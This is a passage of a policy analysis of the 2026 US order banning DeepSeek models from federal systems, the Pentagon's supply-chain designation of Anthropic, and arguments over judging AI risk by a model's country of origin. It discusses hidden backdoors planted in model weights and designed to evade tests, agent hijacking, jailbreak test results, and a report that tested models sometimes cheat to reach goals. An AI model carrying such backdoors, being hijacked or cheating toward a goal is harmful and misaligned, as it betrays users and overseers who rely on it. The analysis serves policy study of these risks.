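In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the order as a "commonsense AI guardrail." He said his No Adversarial AI Act would go further and ban every foreign adversary's models. If Chinese origin is the problem, the order leaves a large gap because it names only one company. An agency could comply by replacing DeepSeek with Moonshot's Kimi K3, which is subject to the same Chinese laws.

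### What counts as a DeepSeek product

The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", but the scope of that phrase is unclear. Woollacott (2026), in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, took it to mean any technology built with the help of DeepSeek's models.

The order almost certainly covers R1 on Microsoft's servers, since Microsoft would be selling a service that consists largely of DeepSeek's model. Perplexity's R1 1776 should count as well, because Perplexity made it by retraining R1's weights. The distilled models that DeepSeek built on Meta's Llama are DeepSeek's own products, although Meta did most of the original training.

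Other cases are harder. CTGT plainly used DeepSeek to develop the model it trained on V4 Flash's outputs, but a model trained this way need not contain any of DeepSeek's weights. Programmers at an American payroll company might also ask DeepSeek to write a few hundred lines of code, check them and put them into a product that the Labor Department buys. On Woollacott's reading, the department would have to remove the product, even if nothing in it showed that DeepSeek had written some of the code.

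The phrase surely has some limit, because other developers have adopted the reinforcement-learning method that DeepSeek published, and a ban on every model trained that way would remove American models too. "Implementations" suggests working copies of DeepSeek's models, which would exclude its published ideas. The payroll case is still unclear under that reading, because the programmers did use a working copy.

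*DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) identified third-party products as a major problem for tracking DeepSeek. An agency can search its phones for DeepSeek's app, but it has to rely on the vendor to find a DeepSeek model inside a coding assistant or customer-service tool, and the vendor may have bought that component from someone else.

### The risks the department listed

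The order summarizes the risks from DeepSeek. The table shows what each risk mainly depends on and whether it would affect a copy that an agency ran on an isolated computer.

| Stated risk | Depends mainly on | Affects an isolated copy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's servers are in China | Hosting | No |
| Chinese law gives the state broad access to private companies' infrastructure | Origin | No, unless the agency installs later versions |
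| DeepSeek collects account details and prompts, and may track users' devices | Hosting | No |
| The models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities | Tests | Yes |
| DeepSeek's iPhone app has critical vulnerabilities | Tests | No |

The server location, the legal powers and the data collection all support the familiar argument that Beijing could demand whatever officials type into DeepSeek's service. The department added that such data, alone or combined with public information, could produce "actionable intelligence" about Americans or government programmes. The argument is strong, and the department could cite DeepSeek's own privacy policy in support.

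Only one of the five risks is about the weights. The department wrote that "the models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". "Malware" could mean harmful code in the files downloaded with a model, which security software can look for, or a hidden trigger in the weights. Nobody has publicly shown either in DeepSeek's official releases. If "vulnerabilities" includes agent hijacking, the department had good evidence available from CAISI's 2025 tests. Bot Mutiny names three of the order's sources (DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House committee report and NowSecure's study of the iPhone app), and none was a search for malware in the weights.

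Tests provided evidence of flaws in the app, but NowSecure had published the results nearly a year and a half before Mullin signed the order, and DeepSeek could have fixed the flaws with an update. The flaws also would not affect an agency that never installs the app.

Mullin's order nevertheless applies to all of these uses. The Dispute Index's *DHS DeepSeek federal ban and China's response* (2026) notes that the order's scope is broader than its discussion of DeepSeek's hosted service. A federal official comparing three sealed bids could no longer use DeepSeek's app, Microsoft's copy of R1 or an offline copy. Most of the department's reasons apply to the app, while only the possibility of malware or other vulnerabilities supports removing the offline copy.

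The wide scope has a practical defence. An agency with thousands of employees would find it easier to enforce a ban on every DeepSeek model than to check that each copy was offline. Agencies also lose little from a ban, because other good models are available, including American open-weight ones. But these arguments would support a simple rule even if nobody had found anything wrong with R1's weights.

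The summary of risks does not mention whether DeepSeek's models could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, or discuss jailbreaks, misalignment or censorship. A purchasing rule can reasonably omit dangerous capabilities, since a criminal could download a DeepSeek model whatever the Treasury did. These capabilities also fit poorly under FASCSA, which defines supply-chain risk as the risk that someone might sabotage or manipulate a product, or take data from it, in order to spy on its users or disrupt its work. A model that helped a user poison someone, as the user had asked, would not obviously meet that definition. The department also did not rely on the charge that DeepSeek had copied American models, which three agencies set out in their joint advisory six weeks after Mullin signed.

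### China's reply and the postponed blacklisting

Asked about the order on October 20, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed "overstretching the concept of national security and politicizing tech and trade issues" and would protect the lawful rights of Chinese businesses. She did not address the data on Chinese servers or the state's power to demand it, which are the best-supported parts of the American case. Her complaint about overstretching is stronger against the ban on offline copies.

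The Trump administration had also let trade affect its treatment of DeepSeek. In June 2026, five weeks before Mullin signed the order, news outlets reported that the Commerce Department had held off adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which names companies that American firms generally need a licence to export to. MEXC's *Trump Administration Delays Blacklisting DeepSeek and 100+ Chinese Tech Companies* (2026) reported that a committee of several agencies had already approved listing DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies. The department had not added anyone to the list since October 2025, the longest pause in more than ten years.

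Unnamed sources said the US delayed the blacklisting to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to the headline of Newsquawk's *US delays blacklisting China's DeepSeek and over 100 Chinese firms* (2026). The two governments were also arguing over tariffs and rare earth metals. A second article on MEXC suggested that listing so many companies at once could have ended their trade truce and led China to retaliate against American businesses there.

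Banning DeepSeek from government computers is consistent with leaving it off the Entity List, because Mullin's order restricts what agencies buy from DeepSeek and the Entity List restricts what Americans sell to it. A government could worry about officials' prompts reaching China and still decide that stopping exports to DeepSeek was not worth a trade war. But the House committee, like Anthropic's Dario Amodei, had been very concerned about DeepSeek's access to American chips. The administration postponed the measure that dealt with chips and went ahead with the one that did little harm to trade.

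The committee may have been right to approve the listing, so the delay is weak evidence about whether DeepSeek is dangerous. It is better evidence of how urgent the administration thought the danger was. The administration put ordinary bargaining first, which it would not have done if it had fully accepted the securitizing claim about DeepSeek.

### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

In March 2026, four months before Mullin's order, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, used the same act against Anthropic, an American company. The department had been using Anthropic's Claude models in military operations since 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

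The dispute was over two restrictions in Anthropic's contracts, which forbade using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and on February 26 the company refused. On March 3 he formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

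Emil Michael, an under secretary, set out most of the reasons in a memorandum. He cited the refusal and Anthropic's ability to change Claude's guardrails and weights. He also described an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael thought this raised concern that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Press reports that Anthropic gave the court linked the episode to the contractor Palantir and the January operation in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

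Hegseth had relied on two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. Section 3252 of the code governing the armed forces defines supply-chain risk as something an "adversary" may do, while FASCSA's section 4713 refers to "any person". Section 4713 also lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier from that agency's contracts without the council recommendation that Mullin's broader order had required. The agency head must find that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

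Anthropic won the case under the narrower law. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco, found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company. Lin called the government's justification an "empty invocation of national security", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she described the record behind the government's actions as "slim". Those actions included an order that defence contractors stop doing any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military.

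The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 against Anthropic in the FASCSA case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk that the act covers. Katsas noted that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users.

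Much of the case depended on whether the verbs "manipulate" and "deny" in FASCSA require a bad motive. The statute covers the risk that a person may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to surveil, deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that Congress wrote this definition with hostile states and other bad actors in mind, so a supplier had to mean harm. The majority read "manipulate" as skilful control and "deny" as declining to allow something, neither of which requires a bad motive. It accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

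Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "sabotage" and "maliciously" in the same list show that by manipulation Congress meant deliberate subversion through deception. Anthropic had told the department openly what it would not allow. Henderson warned that any replacement for Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's terms and becoming a national security threat. Her reading better explains why Congress used such sinister words. The majority can reply that Congress wrote "maliciously" beside only one of the verbs.

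The two sides also disagreed about how much control Anthropic had over a model the department already had. The company said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department can't work with AI systems "trapped in amber". That reasoning would help Mullin defend his ban on offline copies of R1. DeepSeek can't control an offline copy, but an agency that depends on one will eventually want a newer version, which DeepSeek will also have trained.

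On less intrusive measures, the majority accepted that Hegseth could break with Anthropic completely instead of examining each contractor's use of Claude. It found that any mistake in skipping advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic had later argued its case to Hegseth and lost. It also rejected the free-speech claim, reasoning that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for supporting AI regulation.

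CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, wrote that the ruling had turned a protection against foreign espionage into a possible means of coercing contractors. Its members have an interest in being able to set terms for the government. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reported that contractors might become more careful about publicising disputes with the department.

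The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, so both rulings can stand. In mid-October Anthropic was still considering its options, including asking a larger panel of the D.C. Circuit or the US Supreme Court to hear the case.

### Whether a supply-chain risk still has to be foreign

FASCSA's text does not limit the risk to foreign suppliers. Of the three companies, only DeepSeek comes from a country on the legal list of foreign adversaries. In both the DeepSeek and Anthropic cases, officials distrust a maker that can shape what a model does. At the hearing in the Anthropic case, Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description applies equally to models from companies the Pentagon trusts.

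Origin still affected what each company could do about its exclusion. Anthropic could probably have avoided the designation by accepting one contract term. DeepSeek has no comparable offer to make, because no contract could release it from Chinese law. The evidence against the two companies also differed. Anthropic had openly restricted its product in ways that stopped government users from doing things they wanted to do. The department's main case against DeepSeek was an inference from Chinese law and the location of DeepSeek's servers.

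The government also seems to have treated indirect use of the two models differently. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the Justice Department told the California court that the section 3252 designation would let a contractor use Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a military national security system. By contrast, a contractor that used DeepSeek to write payroll software for the Labor Department might well violate Mullin's order.

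Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, a model's safeguards could count as a supply-chain risk. CAISI had criticised DeepSeek's models for complying with malicious requests, while the Pentagon excluded Anthropic partly because Claude would not do everything officials asked. If "deny" means only declining to allow something, R1's refusal to discuss Taiwan and an American model's refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent both fit the definition. An agency head would still have to find that excluding the model was necessary for national security, but courts tend to defer to officials on that question.

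## Why origin became a measure of risk, and whether it should be

FASCSA let officials exclude DeepSeek without testing a model, but it doesn't explain why they wanted to. Four explanations are plausible. Politicians may have led people to see a business rival as a security threat by describing it as one. Officials may have used the laws they had, which dealt with suppliers. American companies may have wanted to keep out a competitor. Or the suspicion may have been reasonable, because the Chinese government can compel Chinese companies to help it. All four could be partly true, so it helps to look for events that each one fails to explain.

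### Securitization

Securitization happens when an audience accepts that a threat justifies exceptional measures, and many speakers presented DeepSeek as such a threat. Early in 2025 Senator Josh Hawley warned that money and data flowing into Chinese AI would work against the United States, and called China "our greatest adversary", according to Biometric Update's *DeepSeek seen as adversarial AI that poses destabilizing threat*. On March 3 Representatives Gottheimer and LaHood announced that they had urged the governors of 47 states to ban DeepSeek from government devices, as Inside Government Contracts' *March 2025 AI Developments Under the Trump Administration* (2025) reports. The other three states were presumably Texas, New York and Virginia, which had already acted, so the audience was officials who could ban the app and had not yet done so.

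Some Americans already talked about Chinese AI as a threat before DeepSeek existed, and R1 gave them a product to talk about. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) codes 25 texts about AI by American agencies, experts and newspapers. It distinguishes talk of threats, in which speakers name an enemy and call for urgent action, from talk of risks, in which they look for the causes of harm and propose to manage them through regulation. In Biden's 2023 executive order, "regulation" made up 20.32% of the coded passages and "militarization" 1.60%. The figures were 3.34% and 10.67% in a 2019 report from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president. That report, written four years before DeepSeek was founded, referred to China 696 times.

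The explanation doesn't fit the measures well. Hawley wanted to stop American firms from collaborating with Chinese AI researchers, which would have been exceptional, but governments mostly changed the rules for their own phones and purchases, which they do all the time. In July 2026 the Trump administration reportedly considered stopping American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. But by July 24 it was backing open models in general while accusing Moonshot of copying American ones, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). The theory also doesn't fit Trump's first response to R1, which was to call it a wake-up call for business, or his administration's decision to postpone blacklisting DeepSeek. The claim that DeepSeek was a security threat led officials to remove it from government computers but not to ban it from the market.

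### The laws officials already had

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, argue that governments turn fears about AI into rules through the institutions they already have. They analysed official documents from the United States, the European Union and China from 2023 to 2025 to find which terms tend to occur within 15 words of each other. "Safety" tended to appear near terms about product certification in the European documents, social stability in the Chinese ones, and "robustness" and "reliability" in the American ones. The best-connected terms in the American documents included "risk", "privacy" and "automated system", and none referred to a foreign country.

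General AI policy therefore gave officials little basis for acting against a model because it was Chinese, while supplier law had already worked against Kaspersky. There were hardly any rules on what a model may do. On July 21, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models must meet the same standards as American ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted the next day that American models had no detailed safety standards yet. Fortune (2026) reported that an executive order of June 2 let the government review powerful new models for up to 30 days before launch, but only under a voluntary framework.

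This explains the form the measures took better than it explains what they targeted. FASCSA would have covered Moonshot or Alibaba just as easily, but Mullin's order names only DeepSeek. No statute required CAISI to score models on CCP talking points. Officials could also act on a model's capabilities when they were concerned enough. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market over security concerns.

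### Commercial interest

OpenAI made its case against DeepSeek on March 13, 2025, in a submission to the White House for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) called R1 noteworthy as a gauge of the competition, "not because of its capabilities", which it rated as at best equal to those of several American models. It compared DeepSeek to Huawei and warned against building on DeepSeek's models in critical infrastructure, because the Chinese Communist Party might force the company to manipulate them and cause harm.

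The submission sorted countries into three tiers. China and a few countries aligned with it made up the bottom tier and would get no "democratic AI". For the top tier, which included America's allies, OpenAI suggested security rules for data centres. These could include a ban on Chinese-made equipment and on models "that violate user privacy and create security risks". It is unclear from the wording whether the ban would cover every Chinese model or only those with such faults.

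OpenAI also used the Chinese threat to argue for policies that would help it at home. It asked for relief from the 781 AI bills it counted in American states, arguing that states could enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. It wanted the freedom to train on copyrighted material, which it said Chinese developers would use anyway, and it wanted the government to buy more AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that treating AI leadership as national security creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation", and cites this submission as one example.

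In one passage, OpenAI treated DeepSeek's weak safeguards as a consequence of its Chinese origin. It wrote that DeepSeek's models were more willing to explain how to commit crimes such as identity fraud, and linked to Cisco's jailbreak test. It attributed this willingness to the CCP's attitude to American intellectual property. But Meta's Llama had done almost as badly in that test, for reasons that had nothing to do with the CCP.

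Some of what OpenAI asked for did happen. It had proposed "reimagining the US AI Safety Institute" and having the government check foreign models for back doors and "malign influence". By June the institute had become CAISI, with "malign foreign influence" among its tasks. The resemblance suggests OpenAI had some effect, though officials might have reached the same idea on their own.

The timing suggests that lobbying did not start the restrictions, since the Navy and Texas had acted about six weeks before OpenAI wrote. American companies also had no single interest. When the administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models in July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Palantir, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter against premature restrictions on open models. OpenAI then signed a version that Microsoft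 published. Forlini doubted that any of this support was disinterested. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and the coding company Replit, another signatory, told her it would welcome the price pressure from Chinese models.

Anthropic didn't sign. In an Anthropic post, Dario Amodei denied ever seeking a ban on open weights and said a ban would mainly protect American companies from competition. He did ask for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, both of which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that White House adviser David Sacks accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition". Commercial interest is a fairly good guide to who will make which argument, but a much worse guide to what the government will do, because powerful companies were on both sides.

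### Warranted suspicion

The suspicion may also have been reasonable from the start. DeepSeek's terms of service placed it under mainland Chinese law. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argues that Beijing could therefore get users' data without the legal process that a country with the rule of law would require. This risk is enough to explain the first device bans, and why Taiwan, Australia and the Czech Republic acted even though none of them had a leading AI developer to protect.

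Concern about Chinese law can't easily explain the ban on offline copies, which send nothing to China. If Chinese law was the problem, Mullin should have excluded Moonshot too. He also had no obvious reason to wait until July 2026, 18 months after R1's release, to sign the order.

Each country's efforts to protect itself can also alarm the other, which Zeng (2025) describes as a security dilemma in *ChatGPT as a security threat*. The success of ChatGPT, an American product, worried Chinese leaders about their technological position and the regime's ideological security, so they regulated generative AI and built up their own. DeepSeek's success then alarmed the Americans. China's 2023 rules requiring AI to reflect "core socialist values" were partly a response to ChatGPT, but two years later the House China committee cited them as evidence against DeepSeek.

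Reasonable suspicion explains most of the early app bans. Existing law explains why the restriction on civilian agencies took the form of an order against a supplier. Neither explains why worry about an app spread to every copy of every DeepSeek model. Securitization explains this better, because talk of an adversary applies equally to a company's servers and its model weights.

### Arguments for judging by origin

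A hostile developer, unlike a careless one, can deliberately put a flaw where it will do the most damage and wait to exploit it. Tim Fist, a technology policy researcher, told the House science committee that Chinese models were probably not an acute threat if people used them only as chatbots. But he saw "a clear vector for national security risks" if American or allied organisations deployed agents built on DeepSeek's models, since an agent can maintain software or act in other ways without a person checking each step.

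The usual reply is that an attacker needs a way to reach the target. DeepSeek could change its hosted model at any time and aim the change at one customer. To compromise a downloaded copy, it would have had to plant the flaw before release, without knowing who would use the model, and any security researcher could then examine the published model for it. That makes a secret operation unlikely, though not impossible. This argument is weaker for an agent with internet access, because a planted flaw could cause it to send data out.

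Defenders of origin can also point to the limits of testing. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which describes a search system whose developers wanted to control every stage of its training, notes that people can retrain a Chinese open-weight model to drop its official views. But good behaviour on the tested subjects doesn't prove that the retrained model is free of other unwanted behaviour or hidden backdoors. The same is true of any model with secret training data, including most American ones, and closed models are even harder for outsiders to inspect. Testing is therefore less reassuring for all of them, but a hidden flaw may still be more likely in some models than in others.

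Another concern is dependence on Chinese models. Senator Tom Cotton (2026) wrote to the Commerce Secretary in July 2026 about American companies' growing reliance on them. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems, priced to undercut American ones. Beijing could let foreign companies build their products around these models and later tell the developers to stop releasing them, or to release worse ones abroad.

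Open weights weaken this argument, because nobody can take back a file that a company has already downloaded. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) advises countries to keep lawfully obtained weights and the machines to run them. It also applies the concern about dependence to the United States. Many of America's allies treat open models as insurance against losing access to closed American ones. If the United States also decided which foreign open models its allies could use, it would control both options. Stored weights become outdated, however, and a company that wants next year's model still depends on whoever makes it.

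### Arguments against

Critics of judging models by origin argue that it is a poor predictor of measurable flaws. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking far better than DeepSeek's models, although the same Chinese laws apply to both developers. Chinese models do differ from American ones on average in refusing political requests about China, but the cause is hard to identify. Liu and colleagues warn that comparing countries can't isolate the effect of regulation, because models from different countries also differ in training data, architecture and alignment choices. They also found that the strictest models were not the hardest to get around.

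A buyer may not care about the cause. A school that can't afford to test models could reasonably guess that a Chinese one will be worse at discussing Tiananmen Square, and it would usually be right. But a guess that a Chinese model would be easier to hijack would have been wrong for GLM-5.2, at least compared with other open models, and a test would have been quite cheap.

A more serious objection is that focusing on China lets dangerous American models through. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) makes this case using the July break-in at Hugging Face. The OpenAI model involved was "run on American chips, in an American data centre, for an American company", so a ban on Chinese models would not have stopped it. In the same week, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that every model it had tested would sometimes cheat to reach a goal. Chatham House concluded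 that knowing where a model was made is little help in deciding how to govern it, and criticised both Beijing and Washington for arguing over who may have models instead of what the models do.

According to Hugging Face's account of its investigation into the break-in, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, staff first sent the attack logs to leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team then ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, and it worked. A ban on Chinese models would have removed that tool, although a good American open-weight model might have done the job as well.

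Defenders can answer that Washington did not ignore American models in 2026. The administration had already pushed two of Anthropic's models off the market, and Axios reported in July that the government had approved the latest models from both OpenAI and Anthropic before their wide release. This is a fair answer to the charge of neglect, but a weaker one to concerns about the break-in, which happened inside OpenAI's research network before any review of a finished product would have begun.

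Amodei's July post is instructive because few people in the industry are more worried about the Chinese government than he is. He thought the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and given only to the Chinese military, and banning published models would not reduce that danger. He wrote that open models may carry more risk of misuse than closed ones but that "it does not matter whether they come from China or anywhere else". He wanted mandatory tests for every sufficiently capable model. His company sells closed models, so he has an interest in stressing the dangers of open ones, but that gives him no obvious reason to play down Chinese origin.

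The last objection is that the label "Chinese" covers very different products. Alibaba's QwQ-32B refused almost nothing when researchers ran its weights locally, while R1 censored heavily. Defenders of judging models by origin reply that Chinese law applies equally to all these companies, whatever their current models do. If so, a rule should cover all of them, as the No Adversarial AI Act would. Mullin's order fails by both standards, since it doesn't cover every company under Chinese law or single out the models that tested worst.

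### How much a test should change the estimate

Whether origin still matters after testing is partly a question of arithmetic. Take some invented numbers. Before any test, a Chinese model has a 5% chance of containing a hidden flaw such as a backdoor, and a similar American model has a 1% chance. A test catches a share *d* of these flaws and never raises a false alarm. If a model starts with probability *p* and passes, the chance that it still has a flaw is

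p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

| Share of flaws the test catches (invented) | Chinese model, after passing | American model, after passing | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 5% | 1% | 4 |
| 10% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 3.6 |
| 80% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.8 |
| 99% | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.04 |

In every row, the Chinese model stays about five times as likely as the other to have a flaw, because the test cuts both models' odds by the same factor. But a buyer has to decide whether the remaining risk is small enough. Suppose an agency will accept up to a 0.5% chance of a flaw. It should reject both models with the weakest test and can accept both with the best one. Origin decides the matter only with the 80% test.

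The answer also depends on how sensitive the work is. If the agency would accept a 2% chance for less sensitive work, then without a test it should take only the American model, but after the 80% test it could take either.

These figures assume that the test works equally well on both models, an assumption that favours critics of judging models by origin. A hostile maker could study the test and design a flaw to get past it. If the test caught only 20% of flaws in the Chinese model but still caught 80% in the American one, a Chinese model that passed would have a 4% chance of having a flaw, 20 times the American figure. This is the best argument for considering origin after testing, and it applies to deliberate backdoors.

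The case for judging a model by its origin hardly applies to ordinary weaknesses. A tester who tries a few hundred jailbreaks learns how often they work, and knowing the model's country of origin adds almost nothing.

The result depends heavily on the 5% starting estimate, and nobody knows the real figure. If it were 1.5%, the Chinese model would have a 0.3% chance of a flaw after passing the 80% test, and the agency could accept it even for sensitive work. Nobody has publicly shown a backdoor, which should lower the estimate, but not to zero. People who disagree about DeepSeek's weights often agree about the tests but not about the starting estimate.

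### China's warnings about American models

Chinese officials judge American AI in much the same way. In June 2026 the Ministry of State Security warned about relay services, middlemen who give Chinese users access to foreign models such as Claude and GPT. The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026) reports that the ministry was worried about leaks and unauthorised transfers of data abroad. American states had raised similar concerns about DeepSeek's app.

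On July 8 a Chinese regulator said that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, contained a "security backdoor". According to Tom's Hardware's *China alleges that Claude Code contains backdoors, calls mechanism 'a serious threat'*, versions released between April and June could send a user's location and identity to remote servers without consent. AFP's *China warns of ‘security backdoor’ in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026) reported that Anthropic bars users in China, though some get in through proxies, and that the company called the mechanism a measure against abuse.

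The dispute closely resembles the one over the China Mobile code on DeepSeek's login page. In both cases a foreign product contained code that could send out identifying details, critics called it a backdoor, and it may have had an ordinary purpose. In the Chinese regulator's favour, its warning let users fix the fault, whereas no update makes a DeepSeek product acceptable under Mullin's order. Tom's Hardware reported that users could either uninstall Claude Code or update it, although The Next Web's *China and the US are now warning against each other’s AI* described the warning as telling companies to drop the tool.

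### Effects on cooperation with China

China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. Such contact seems to have stopped in 2025. At the Paris AI summit that February, three weeks after R1's release, Vice President JD Vance warned that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies and surveillance. China signed the summit's declaration and the United States did not. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, described talks held in September 2026 as the two countries' first AI dialogue. That overlooks the Geneva meeting but suggests they held no formal dialogue in 2025.

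DeepSeek may not have been the reason that talk of shared AI risks faded in 2025. The Trump administration disliked talk of AI safety in general and rescinded Biden's executive order on AI the day R1 came out. The events of that year could mean that judging models by origin displaced talk of shared risks, or that the administration did not care whether either country's models were safe.

In 2026 the United States acted against Chinese AI companies while also agreeing to talks with China about the risks of AI. On September 8 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. Later that month Xi Jinping visited Washington and told Trump that their countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). The governments agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI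 incidents. On October 20 the Department of Homeland Security published the order against DeepSeek that Mullin had signed in July. Three weeks later Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep humans in control of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that a country acting only for its own security can still protect others, for example by making its developers block help with biological weapons. Its precautions tend to help everyone if it fears the technology's dangers, but they may not if it mainly fears losing to a rival. Removing DeepSeek from the Treasury's computers, for example, does nothing for the safety of people in China or Brazil.

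The July test of Kimi K3's hacking ability by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, was more useful in this respect. They named no Chinese partner, so the test was cooperation between allies on a third country's product. But a Chinese official worried about hackers could also use the results, and would have little use for a score for agreement with CCP talking points. The institutes warned that their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability was less certain than those for other models because it came from a single benchmark. More testing could resolve that uncertainty, and the Chinese could do some of it. Amodei thought mandatory testing would have to be global to work, and that Beijing might agree to some of it because it has its own reasons to fear biological weapons.

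Cooperation has been limited so far. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments don't even use the same name for their dialogue. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term, while China's State Council calls it the AI Dialogue. The incident channel will also need some trust, because a warning from Beijing about a Chinese model is of little use if Washington assumes it is a trick. In mid-November, with the next talks due that month, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.
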